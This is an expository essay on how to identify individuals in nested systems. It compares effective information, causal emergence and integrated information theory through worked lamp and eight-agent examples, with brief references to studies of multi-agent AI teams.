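# One Best Level or Many: Identifying Individuals in Nested Systems

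## Nested systems, levels and the two ways of naming individuals

A nested system is a system whose parts are also systems. Organisms contain cells, ant colonies contain ants, and companies contain departments, which contain teams, which contain people. Biologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have asked which of these things are individuals, meaning bounded parts of the world that count as one thing. Several groups have devised formal methods for scoring each candidate, but they disagree over whether only the best-scoring candidate is a real individual or whether real individuals can exist at several levels at once.

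Whether something counts as an individual depends on the criterion used. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Information Theory of Individuality* that most worker ants never reproduce, yet the colony persists and adapts because a few members breed and the others work hard. A criterion that requires individuals to reproduce therefore excludes most of the ants in the nest.

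The same puzzle now arises with AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools for tasks such as editing files and sending messages. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a lone agent and to a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders all running on the same model. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the researchers set a safety goal and a cost goal that no program could meet together. With the model Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the lone agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, the difference was about one point. Someone who had seen only the lone Mythos Preview agent would have badly misjudged the team.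 Still, a difference in behaviour does not by itself make the team an individual. A traffic jam can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards, and few people would call the jam an individual for that reason.

A team of nine is no longer large. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) reports that a lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, claiming tasks and sharing notes through a common database. If several such teams form a department, there are several candidates for the individual: the agent that edits a file, the team that hands over a proof, and the department that the rest of the company deals with.

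### One winner or several

A level, or scale, is a way of describing a system at a given degree of detail, from its smallest parts up to large groupings. Single-scale selection is the rule that, of competing levels that overlap, only the highest-scoring one counts. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022), which presents a theory of consciousness, states the rule most plainly: "what exists is what exists the most". The score is integrated information, which is roughly how much causal power over itself a system loses when it is cut at its weakest point. Among candidates that share parts, only the one with the highest score exists as an entity. Two departments with no member in common could both count, but a department and a team inside it could not.

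Albantakis and colleagues hold that every experience is definite, containing what it contains and no more. They infer that whatever underlies an experience must also have definite borders, so they count only one of the overlapping nested systems as an individual. Someone who asks about ant colonies or software teams, and not about consciousness, needs a different reason to choose only one. That reason may be a worry about counting causes twice. If the neurons already cause an arm to move, it is unclear what is left for the brain as a whole to cause. Philosophers call this the causal exclusion argument, and it usually supports choosing the smallest parts.

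In 2013, Erik Hoel and co-authors reversed the argument. They selected the level with the most effective information (the information that a state set by intervention carries about the next state), so a coarse level could be chosen over the finest one. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) calls that result counterintuitive and now keeps every level that makes its own causal contribution.

This is a form of pluralism, the view that individuals at several nested levels can be equally real. Pluralists disagree about what qualifies a level as having individuals.

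Permissive pluralism accepts every level. The closest principle in biology is that no level of causality is privileged, which Noble and Bourret (2026), in *The principles of systems biology*, regard as a mathematical necessity. Their example is a cell's voltage, a property of the whole cell that opens and closes the molecular channels whose currents produce it, so causes run both up and down. According to *Biological Relativity Requires Circular Causality but Not Symmetry of Causation*, the principle holds "a priori", before any measurement. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that runs from physics to sociology, prefers "strata" to "hierarchies" for a similar reason, to avoid suggesting that some levels are more fundamental. These positions don't settle what counts as an individual, since one can accept that a whole cell acts on its molecules without accepting that every grouping of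 molecules is an individual.

Earned pluralism accepts every level that passes a stated test. Krakauer and colleagues allow individuals to be nested and individuality to come in degrees, but they keep only the divisions of a system that meet strict criteria. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, keep the levels that score higher than every finer level beneath them. They reject the permissive view because it cannot explain why some descriptions work so much better than others, such as why it makes sense to describe a computer as an operating system but not as a set of random clumps of transistors.

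According to purpose-relative pluralism, what counts as an individual depends on the question being asked. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. They borrow an example from Niels Bohr, in which whether a stick is part of the person wielding it depends on the activity. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. That objection seems too quick, because speed is also relative to a frame of reference, yet whether a driver broke the speed limit is still an objective matter. A more serious problem for the view is that Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary and concede that it is unclear which principles for choosing one are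 defensible.

### Grain and boundary

Bohr's stick raises the question of whether the stick is part of the person or the surroundings. How finely to describe the person, as a body, organs or cells, is a separate question. The two are easy to confuse because both lead to talk of "levels". The first is like choosing how to crop a photograph, and the second is like choosing its resolution.

The boundary separates a candidate individual from its environment, while the grain is how finely the system is described. A boundary can be hard to draw even when nobody disputes the grain. A virus, for example, encodes only a small fraction of the proteins it needs to copy itself and takes over the host cell's machinery for the rest. Krakauer and colleagues observe that the active parasite therefore consists largely of things the host encodes.

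Effective information compares descriptions of the same whole system at different grains to find the one with the strongest causal relationships. Autonomy, the information that a candidate individual's present state carries about its own next state, compares boundaries. The two measures can therefore pick out different levels of one organisation without contradicting each other. Integrated information compares both boundaries and grains. Albantakis and colleagues fix the size of the units and look for the set that scores highest. They hold that one should in principle repeat this search for every size of unit, from brain regions down to atoms, and use the same score to choose the grain.

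### States, transition tables and coarse-graining

A state is a complete condition that a system can be in at a given moment. A faulty lamp, for example, might have three states, bright, dim and off. While lit, it flickers, and whichever of the two lit states it is in now, it is equally likely to be bright or dim a second later. Once off, it stays off. A transition table (called a transition probability matrix in the literature) has a row for each present state, which gives the probability of each next state. Each row adds up to 1.

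| Now | Next: bright | Next: dim | Next: off |
|---|---|---|---|
| bright | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| dim | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| off | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Coarse-graining means merging several fine states into one coarser state. We get the coarser table by adding up the chances of landing in each state of the destination group, then averaging over the states in the starting group. If bright and dim merge into "on", then on leads to on and off leads to off, each with probability 1, and the flicker drops out of the description. Merging bright with off instead makes a simple mechanism look erratic, because the merged state leads back to itself with probability 0.75 (the average of 0.5 and 1) and dim leads to either state with probability 0.5. Jansma and Hoel warn that most groupings chosen at random are junk of this kind.

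The lamp has only five groupings, including the one that merges nothing and the one that merges everything. Five states can be grouped in 52 ways, eight in 4,140 and ten in 115,975. Jansma and Hoel could try every grouping for systems of eight states, but for networks of 40 they had to use a shortcut that samples paths from fine to coarse. The number of possible boundaries also grows, though more slowly. With eight parts, there are 255 ways to choose one or more of them as the candidate individual.

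### Information, and setting a state instead of watching it

The scores are amounts of information, and the basic quantity is entropy, which measures uncertainty about a state in bits:

H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

The sum runs over the possible states s, and P(s) is the probability of state s. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0 because its outcome is certain. Someone who knows the lamp is lit has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether its next state will be bright or dim, but someone who knows it is off has no uncertainty about its next state.

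Mutual information measures how far knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(S; R) = H(R) − H(R | S)

Here H(R | S) is the average uncertainty about R that remains after one learns S. Let S be whether the lamp is on or off now, and R whether it is on or off a second later. If on and off are equally likely now, H(R) is 1 bit and learning S removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

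Now suppose the lamp has been off all week. An observer who works from the week's record gets an entropy of 0, and so a mutual information of 0, because the record contains no variation, even though the mechanism has not changed. Hoel gives the example of a logic gate that copies its own value. Only someone who considers both of its values equally can say that its being 1 now is sufficient and necessary for its being 1 next. The observer can solve this problem by intervening, switching the lamp on and off equally often and noting what follows. Interventions are written with do(), so p(next | do(on)) means the probability of the next state after somebody switches the lamp on, whereas p(next | on) means the probability after somebody finds it on.

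Watching can mislead in another way. If the lamp's owner always dims it shortly before pulling the plug at bedtime, the record will show dim followed by off, even though dimming doesn't turn the lamp off. The owner's habit causes both. Jansma and Hoel show that the two kinds of probability are the same in a system with no such hidden influences, where the next state depends only on the present one (a Markov chain), so the same table can be used for setting and for watching.

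The measures can still differ in how much weight they give each starting state. Effective information and integrated information weight all states equally. The measures of Krakauer and colleagues weight states by how often they appear in the data. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) treats this as a weakness, because those frequencies depend on where the system started and, until it settles down, on how long someone observed it.

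### Eight agents and one task

The methods are easier to compare on a system small enough to work through by hand. The example used from here on, including its numbers, is invented.

Eight AI agents pass a single task around, and the state of the system is whoever holds it. Agents A1 and A2 make up team A, and teams B, C and D have two members each in the same way. Teams A and B form one department, teams C and D the other. At each step the task stays within the holder's team with probability 0.80, or 0.40 for each member, the holder included. It goes to the sister team in the same department with probability 0.15 and to the other department with probability 0.05, spread evenly over the agents there. Teammates have identical rows, so four lines are enough to give the whole 8-by-8 table:

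| Task now with | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 or A2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| B1 or B2 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| C1 or C2 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| D1 or D2 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

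Each state is the agent holding the task, so merging states means grouping agents. When agents are grouped into teams, the task stays in the same team with probability 0.80, moves to the sister team with probability 0.15, and moves to each of the other two teams with probability 0.025. When they are grouped into departments, it stays in the same department with probability 0.95 and moves to the other with probability 0.05. Agents, teams and departments are three of the 4,140 possible groupings. These three are the ones on the organisation chart, but a score computed from the table alone may pick out different ones.

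Describing the eight agents as four teams sets only the grain, because all eight remain in the system. To test a boundary, one could, for example, treat A1 and A2 as the system and the other six agents as its environment, then check how well the pair's current state predicts its next state.

In the full table, the columns as well as the rows add up to 1, so in the long run each agent holds the task an eighth of the time. A long enough record therefore gives the same starting frequencies as a set of interventions that hands the task to all eight agents equally often. A short record may not, because a task that starts in team A has about a 60 per cent chance of staying in that team's department for ten steps in a row. Someone who watched only that long could conclude that the organisation has four members.

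## Choosing the level with the most effective information

One way to choose between agents, teams and departments is to score every grouping and keep the one with the highest score. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi did this with effective information (EI) in their 2013 theory of causal emergence. They counted a system as causally emergent if some coarser level scored higher than the finest one. Hoel has since replaced the theory, but it is still the clearest case of single-scale selection applied to grain, and researchers still use EI.

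### The search, step by step

The search starts from a complete transition table for the finest level. The researcher lists every way of merging its states and works out the coarser table for each grouping. For each table, the researcher then sets the system to every state equally often and calculates how many bits of information the chosen state gives about the next one. The researcher selects the grouping with the most bits.

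*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) specifies that setting a merged state means setting each of its members equally often. Setting the flickering lamp to "on", for example, means setting it to bright half the time and to dim the other half. If on and off are each set in half of the trials, then bright and dim are each set in a quarter. At the finest level, bright, dim and off are each set in a third of the trials. The weights therefore change with the level, and most of the dispute over the theory concerns that change.

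For the lamp, the whole search fits in a small table.

| Grouping of the lamp's states | EI (bits) |
|---|---|
| bright, dim, off (nothing merged) | 0.918 |
| bright with dim; off | 1 |
| bright with off; dim | 0.049 |
| dim with off; bright | 0.049 |
| all three together | 0 |

On and off win, by 0.082 bits. The two groupings that mix a lit state with the unlit one score almost nothing.

### Determinism, degeneracy and size

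Let S be the state that the researcher sets and R the state that follows. EI is the mutual information between them when all n states of S are equally likely:

EI = H(R) − H(R | S)

It can't exceed log₂ n, which it reaches only when every state leads to a successor of its own with certainty. A system can fall short of this maximum in two ways. One is noise, where a state may lead to any of several successors. Determinism measures how free a system is of noise:

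determinism = 1 − H(R | S) / log₂ n

The other is overlap, where several states lead to the same successor, so that the successor reveals little about where the system came from. Hoel and his co-authors call this degeneracy:

degeneracy = 1 − H(R) / log₂ n

Effectiveness is determinism minus degeneracy. The two 1s cancel, leaving

effectiveness = (H(R) − H(R | S)) / log₂ n = EI / log₂ n

and therefore

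EI = effectiveness × log₂ n

A system that cycles through four states in a fixed order has determinism 1, degeneracy 0 and an EI of 2 bits. If each of the four states leads to all four with equal probability, determinism is 0 and so is EI. EI is also 0 if all four lead to the same state, because determinism and degeneracy are then both 1.

The factor log₂ n is the size term. In 2016 Hoel defended it by comparing a light switch to a dial with 256 settings, each giving its bulb a different brightness. Both have an effectiveness of 1, but the switch has an EI of 1 bit and the dial 8 bits. Without the size term, the two would score the same, even though someone can do much more with the dial.

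### Why a coarser level can win

Merging states always reduces the size term, so a coarser level can have more effective information only if its effectiveness rises by a larger factor than the size term falls. Merging can raise effectiveness by removing noise and overlap. If a state leads at random to one of several successors, merging all those successors into one group removes the randomness from the table. If several states lead to the same successor, merging them all removes the overlap.

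The standard example has eight states. Each of the first seven leads to any of those seven with probability 1/7, and the eighth always leads to itself. The states could represent seven agents who pass a task around at random and an eighth who always keeps its task. If all eight states are set equally often, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the eight, so H(R) is 3 bits. Knowing the starting state leaves an average uncertainty of 7/8 × log₂ 7, or 2.456 bits. EI is the difference, 0.544 bits, and effectiveness is 0.181.

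Merging the first seven states gives a table with two states, each of which always repeats. Its EI is 1 bit and its effectiveness is 1. Effectiveness rises by a factor of 5.5 while the size term falls by a factor of 3, so EI is 0.456 bits higher at the coarse level.

In a critical 2017 post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses a version with no randomness. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 stays where it is. The fine level again has an EI of 0.544 bits, but this time the whole shortfall comes from overlap, since determinism is 1 and degeneracy is 0.819. Merging the first seven states again raises EI to 1 bit.

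A coarser description can raise EI in larger systems in the same way. Hoel describes a network of six logic gates, each of which switches on only if both of its inputs were on. The network is deterministic, but many of its 64 states share successors, so its degeneracy is 0.59 and its EI is 2.43 bits out of a possible 6. In a coarser description with eight states, each state has a different successor, and EI is 3 bits.

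### Scoring the eight agents

If all eight agents are given the task equally often, they are also equally likely to hold it next, because each column of the eight-agent table adds up to 1. The same is true of teams and departments, so degeneracy is 0 at all three levels and only noise lowers the scores.

For an agent, the uncertainty about who holds the task next is

2 × 0.40 × log₂(1/0.40) + 2 × 0.075 × log₂(1/0.075) + 4 × 0.0125 × log₂(1/0.0125) = 1.934 bits

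For a team it is

0.80 × log₂(1/0.80) + 0.15 × log₂(1/0.15) + 2 × 0.025 × log₂(1/0.025) = 0.934 bits

and for a department it is

0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) = 0.286 bits

Subtracting each from its maximum gives EI, and dividing EI by the same maximum gives effectiveness.

| Level | States | Maximum (bits) | Uncertainty (bits) | EI (bits) | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 8 | 3 | 1.934 | 1.066 | 0.355 |
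| Teams | 4 | 2 | 0.934 | 1.066 | 0.533 |
| Departments | 2 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.714 |

Agents and teams have exactly the same effective information. Teammates have identical rows, so knowing which member of a team holds the task doesn't help predict where it goes next, and the task is equally likely to land on either member of the team that receives it. Describing the agents separately therefore adds 1 bit to the maximum and 1 bit to the uncertainty, and the two cancel.

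Hoel points out that when every row of a table contains the same probabilities in some order and every column has the same total, setting all the states equally often yields as much information as possible. No coarser level of such a system can have a higher EI than the finest one. The eight-agent table meets both conditions, so none of the 4,140 groupings has an EI above 1.066 bits, and only agents and teams reach that figure. Every other grouping either combines agents from different teams, which loses information, or merges some pairs of teammates but not others, which gives the teams unequal weights.

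By the 2013 standard, then, this organisation has no causal emergence, since no coarser level has a higher EI than the agents. The tie also depends on the particular probabilities. If each agent kept the task with probability 0.60 and handed it to its teammate with probability 0.20, instead of 0.40 each, the table for teams wouldn't change, so their EI would stay at 1.066 bits. The EI for agents would rise to 1.217 bits, and they alone would have the highest EI.

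If one scores the same levels by effectiveness, departments score highest both before and after that change. EI and effectiveness use the same transition table and interventions, and differ only in whether they include the size term. Which level of an organisation is "the" causal one can therefore depend on whether the measure rewards a description for having more states. EI favours a description that distinguishes many possibilities, even if it predicts each of them poorly, while effectiveness favours one that gets close to its own maximum, however small that maximum is.

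### Two blocks

The same disagreement is one reason Hoel gave up EI as the test of emergence in 2025. His example has eight states in two blocks of four. At first, each state leads to each of the four states in its own block with probability 0.25. He then raises each state's probability of repeating itself step by step until it reaches 1. Throughout, he compares the eight states with the two blocks.

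| Chance that a state repeats | EI, eight states | EI, two blocks | Effectiveness, eight states | Effectiveness, two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 0.625 | 1.451 | 1 | 0.484 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the start, the system clearly has two parts, and the states within each part behave identically. EI is the same at both levels, so the blocks add nothing on the 2013 test, but effectiveness triples from one third at the lower level to 1 at the higher one. As the eight states become more distinct, this gain shrinks, and it reaches zero when each state has its own predictable future. Hoel takes this as evidence that EI underestimates causal emergence.

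The eight agents are a noisier version of the same case. Moving from agents to teams leaves the information unchanged at 1.066 bits, but effectiveness rises from 0.355 to 0.533 solely because the maximum falls from 3 bits to 2. Hoel counts the rise as a causal contribution because the relationships between the coarser states are more reliable. Readers who think a higher level should provide more information about what happens next will be less impressed. Moving from teams to departments is even harder to count as a gain, since effectiveness rises again even though a third of the information is lost.

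Hoel no longer thinks the size term is necessary, because his newer theory divides the gains among levels and doesn't require choosing a single best one. He adds that someone who wants a single detailed level can put the term back. That seems reasonable, but it means the measure alone doesn't determine how much detail is worth having.

### Equal weights at every level

Aaronson thinks the gain in the seven-plus-one example is "a normalization issue". If all eight fine states get equal weight, the merged state gets 7/8 of the weight and the eighth state gets 1/8. The 2013 procedure instead gives them half each. Aaronson wants the coarse weights to follow from the fine ones. The gain then disappears, because anyone who knows the fine state can work out the coarse one and so can predict at least as well. The general result is called the data processing inequality.

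The table below gives the information in the seven-plus-one example under three ways of setting the weights.

| Weights | Eight states | Two merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for the eight states, carried up to the merged ones | 0.544 bits | 0.544 bits |
| Equal for the two merged states, carried down to the eight | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Equal at each level separately (the 2013 rule) | 0.544 bits | 1 bit |

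In the second row, the eighth state gets half the trials and each of the other seven gets a fourteenth. With these weights, the fine description also has 1 bit of effective information (EI). The coarse level has more EI only when the two levels have different weights, and the gain grows as the weights move further apart. With 99 states that move at random and one that repeats, the fine level has 0.081 bits of EI and the coarse level still has 1 bit. The repeating state's share of the trials rises from a hundredth at the fine level to a half at the coarse level.

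Hoel answered in the comments under Aaronson's post, mainly with an analogy to communication. Someone sending messages over a noisy line can get more through by using a code that avoids the line's errors. Using the eight states as eight different messages produces constant mistakes, but using the first seven as one message and the eighth as another delivers 1 bit every time, which is the most this line can carry. Hoel sees a coarse level as such a code. He considers the data processing inequality irrelevant because it concerns what one can do to a message after receiving it.

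The analogy explains well why it can be better to intervene on coarse states, but it doesn't show that the fine description lacks anything. A sender who thinks in terms of all eight states can send the same bit with the same code, by choosing the eighth state half the time. The coarse description's contribution is a good choice of interventions.

Hoel also replies that Aaronson's requirement leads to absurd results, because measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would require knowing how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each position of the switch. He repeats the point in 2025. It is a good argument against always starting with equal weights for the finest states, since people don't choose a switch's position according to how many arrangements correspond to it. But one can weight the two positions equally and divide each position's weight among its arrangements, as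 in the second row of the table. The weights then agree across levels, measuring the switch doesn't require counting arrangements, and the coarse level still has no advantage in bits.

Aaronson's objection therefore seems right about EI, but it doesn't apply to the eight-agent scores. All four teams are the same size, and so are both departments, so weighting the agents equally also weights the teams equally and the departments equally. This is also why EI couldn't rise in that example. If one team had seven members and another had one, equal weights for the agents would give the teams unequal weights, and the objection would fully apply.

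### Which interventions to count

Even with agreement across levels, we must still choose which weights to use. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022) discusses three options. The first is to weight states by how often they occur, but that brings back the problem of the lamp that stayed off all week. The second is to weight all states equally, which avoids that problem but counts far-fetched alternatives as much as likely ones. If a friend fails to water your plant and it dies, the friend's failure seems to be the cause. But the plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, and equal weighting treats her visit as just as likely as the friend's. The third option is to consider only states close to the actual one.

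Comolatti and Hoel then compared a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields, using an eight-state system that moves back and forth between two groups of states. Every measure was higher at the coarse level in at least some cases, and the choice of weights generally made little difference. EI was the most conservative measure. So a coarser level can strengthen causal relationships in some sense even when the weights agree. But most of the other measures have no size term, so the result supports effectiveness more than it supports EI. In *Emergence as the conversion of information*, Varley and Hoel (2022) accept that total mutual information can never rise at a coarser level. They argue that information changes type there, and that more of it is available only from several parts taken together.

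Hoel still recommends equal weights in his 2025 theory, though he no longer needs them to find emergence. Jansma and Hoel also weight states equally at each level. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) gives every coarse state equal weight and then spreads that weight evenly over the fine states inside it, as the 2013 theory did. It also lets a researcher merge only the starting states and keep the outcomes in full detail.

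For an organisation of AI agents, the choice of weights could follow from who can intervene and how. If a dispatcher can only send tasks to teams, and sends each team the same number, equal weights for teams describe something that happens. If people assign tasks to individual agents, weights for agents make more sense. This gives the weights a reason, but it gives up the idea that the procedure finds a best level without anyone having to say what it is for. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that there is no empirical basis for preferring equal weights to others.

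### Groupings that are hard to interpret

The survey also reports the objection that the 2013 theory places too few limits on which states one may merge. Suppose someone merges agents A1 and C1, who work in different departments. The probability that the task goes next to A2 is 0.40 if A1 has it and 0.0125 if C1 has it. The merged table gives the average, about 0.21, which is wrong for both agents. "Setting the merged state" is also ambiguous, because the effect depends on whether one sets A1 or C1.

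The order in which one merges states and time steps can also change the result. If one merges the lamp's bright and off states, the merged state leads back to itself with probability 0.75 after one second. Applying the merged table twice gives a probability of 0.6875 after two seconds. Following the three original states for two seconds and then merging them gives 0.75.

In 2016 Hoel explicitly allowed merged states to contain members that behave differently. By 2025 he was checking each grouping first. He starts the system in every possible state, follows it for five steps at both levels, and discards any grouping whose predictions differ from those of the fine table. In the eight-agent example, teams and departments pass this test, while the pair of A1 and C1 fails. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) adds the requirement that a coarse state be a good enough stand-in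 for the fine states it summarises. A grouping whose own behaviour is predictable can still fail this second test if it loses too much detail.

### Causes, explanations and single winners

Even a sound score might measure how well a level explains a system rather than what causes things to happen in it. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that Hoel's approach supports emergence only in the explanatory sense. Describing the lamp as on or off may help us predict what our interventions will do, but it doesn't give the lamp a causal power that its three fine states lacked. Hoel has at times claimed more, describing causal emergence in Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) as a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real".

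Dewhurst's reading fits the arithmetic better, because every coarse table follows from the fine one and the advantage in EI depends on weights the researcher supplies. The scores can still be useful, since it can be an objective fact that one description supports more reliable interventions than another, but they are weak evidence that a team is an individual in its own right. Varley and Hoel themselves note that nobody has proved EI to be the unique measure of causation.

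Keeping only the level with the maximum is a separate problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on the measure. The rule was included in the 2013 theory partly to avoid counting causes twice, and Hoel has since dropped it. In the eight-agent organisation, the rule discards departments because 0.714 bits is less than 1.066. Yet a manager can still correctly predict which department will have the task at the next step 95 per cent of the time.

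## Choosing the one system with the most integrated information

Hoel has dropped the rule that only one level counts, but the rule is still essential to integrated information theory (IIT), the theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi first published in 2004. IIT applies it more strictly than the 2013 theory of causal emergence did, because it uses its score, integrated information (φs), to choose a system's boundary as well as its grain. A neuroscientist may have good reasons to study a system that overlaps with a higher-scoring one, but according to IIT the lower-scoring system isn't a conscious subject.

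### The weakest cut

IIT describes a system as a set of units, each with two states. A unit's next state can depend on the present states of all the units, but not on the other units' next states. The eight-agent table breaks this condition because there is only one task, so if A1 has it next, no other agent can. To calculate φs, we have to give each agent a state of its own.

Suppose each agent is either busy or idle, and A1 and A2 are both busy now. A2 follows A1 closely. It will be busy next with probability 0.90 if A1 is busy now and 0.10 if A1 is idle. A1 follows A2 only loosely, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40.

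We first separate the system from its background, which is everything outside it. To work out what the system will do next, we hold the background in its present state. To work out what led to the system's present state, we average over the background's possible past states, weighted by how likely each is. For simplicity, we assume that the other six agents don't affect this pair.

The second step is to find the next state that the system does most to bring about. Each possible next state s′ gets the score

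p(s′ | s) × log₂ [p(s′ | s) / p(s′)]

where s is the present state and p(s′) is the probability of s′ when all present states are equally likely. The logarithm measures how far the system raises the probability of s′ above chance. The factor in front lowers the score if the system could easily end up in some other state. The probability that both agents are busy next is 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, against a chance level of 0.25, so this state scores 0.600. The other three next states score less.

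The third step is to cut the system by replacing one or more connections with noise. The unit at the receiving end then behaves as if the sender were equally likely to be in either state. If we cut A2's influence on A1, A1 will be busy with probability 0.50 instead of 0.60, and the probability that both are busy falls from 0.54 to 0.45. The loss is

p(s′ | s) × log₂ [p(s′ | s) / p_cut(s′ | s)] = 0.54 × log₂ (0.54 / 0.45) = 0.142

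| Influence cut | Probability that both are busy next | Loss | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 on A1 | 0.45 | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| A1 on A2 | 0.30 | 0.458 | 0.458 |
| both | 0.25 | 0.600 | 0.300 |

The weakest cut is the one with the lowest loss per connection, counting every connection that could run across the cut, whether or not the units use it. Without this division, a cut through the middle of a large system would look strong merely because it crosses so many connections. φs is the total loss from the weakest cut, which is 0.142 for this pair. One then repeats the calculation backwards, from the present state to the past state that best accounts for it, and keeps the lower of the two results, which are equal here.

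Albantakis and colleagues justify taking the lowest value each time with the principle that "nothing exists more than the least it exists". If A2 had no effect on A1, the pair would have a φs of 0, however strongly A1 affected A2.

### From scores to complexes

A1 on its own also scores 0, because its next state depends on A2 and not on itself. A2 alone scores 0 for the same reason. If nothing existed except these two agents, the pair would therefore be a complex, which is IIT's term for a system with a higher φs than every other system that overlaps it. A smaller system can also score higher than a larger one that contains it. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, two of the units together score 0.17, all three score 0.13, and one of the pair alone scores 0.06, so the pair is the complex.

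A world can contain several complexes as long as they don't overlap. To find them, one takes the highest-scoring system, discards every candidate that shares a unit with it, and repeats the search among the rest. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) do this for eight units, labelled A to H, in *System Integrated Information*. Unit F, which strongly influences itself, comes first with 0.49. A, B, C, D and E together come next with 0.12, followed by G and H together with 0.06.

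The five units A to E form a complex because strong connections link them in a loop, from A to B and so on to E, then back to A. Any chain of two, three or four of them has a weak point, because cutting the inputs to its first unit breaks no strong connection. Adding the fifth unit closes the loop and removes the weak point, so φs rises sharply. Adding F, G or H creates a new weak point. The trio C, D and E is therefore not a subject. G and H together are one, even though their φs is half that of the five, because a complex only needs a higher φs than any set that overlaps it, not a particular score.

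### Counting causes once

Earlier versions of IIT allowed complexes to overlap partly or wholly, according to *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018). The third version, from 2014, introduced the exclusion postulate, which requires a conscious system to have one definite set of units. Under the principle of maximal existence, this is the set with the highest φs.

One argument for exclusion appeals to the definiteness of experience. Someone who wakes up and sees a bedroom experiences the whole scene, not just its left side, which Albantakis and colleagues regard as irrefutable. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, who are largely sympathetic to IIT, think exclusion is a reasonable assumption but "not obvious from introspection" (*Integrated information theory*, 2026). Their caution seems justified, because if a smaller part of the same brain were experiencing only the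 left side, the person looking at the whole room would notice nothing unusual. Introspection can therefore show that an experience has definite contents without showing that it is the only experience in that brain.

In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) make the other argument, which is that a single unit's causal power should not be counted more than once. If A1's influence on A2 helps to make the team a subject, the same influence can't also help to make the department a subject. They also apply this idea within a complex, so when they merge small units into larger ones, no small unit may belong to two of the larger ones, or belong to one while passing on the effects of another.

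Double counting is a good reason not to add a team's causal power to that of its members. A shopper who adds the weight of a bag of apples to the weight of the apples in it gets the wrong total, but can avoid the mistake without denying that the apples exist. IIT needs a further premise to conclude that only one of the overlapping systems exists, namely that to exist is to have causal power of one's own. Albantakis and colleagues do accept that to be is to have cause–effect power, but the double-counting argument gives readers who don't share that view little reason to accept exclusion.

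### What the winner is made of

A system whose φs is too low for it to be the complex can still be part of the complex. If a brain region is a complex, its units might be single neurons or small columns of neurons, and IIT must specify which. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues call the correct units the complex's intrinsic units. A group of small units can count as one intrinsic unit only if its φs is higher than that of any system made from its own parts. Its φs can be lower than that of larger systems or ones that partly overlap it, whereas the complex must have higher φs than every overlapping system at every grain.

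The test prevents researchers from merging nearly independent things. In one example, each small unit scores 0.024 alone, while two unconnected neighbours score 0 as a pair. If each raises the other's probability of switching on by 0.01, the pair scores 0.005, which is less than either member's score, so they can't be merged. If the increase is 0.25, the pair outscores its members and may count as one unit.

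In three other simulated systems, merging raised φs well above anything the finest units could reach.

| Finest units | Highest φs among systems of finest units | Coarse system | φs of the coarse system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | one merged pair | 0.788 |
| 4 | 0.044 | two merged pairs | 1.004 |
| 8 | 0.135 | two groups of four | 1.118 |

In the system of four, a unit is very likely to switch on only when both members of the other pair are on. Each merged pair counts as on only if both its members are on, so merging turns four noisy units into two that largely copy each other. In the system of eight, each group's state depends only on what one of its members, the output unit, does over two time steps. Marshall and colleagues compare this to a black box, where one looks at the output and ignores the inner workings.

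The two larger examples show that a coarse system can have more integrated information than any of the fine ones, but not that these particular coarse systems are complexes. That would require checking every other way of merging the units. There are 14 ways to turn the states of two small units into an on or off state for the merged unit. For four small units over two time steps, Marshall and colleagues' formula gives about 10⁷⁷ ways.

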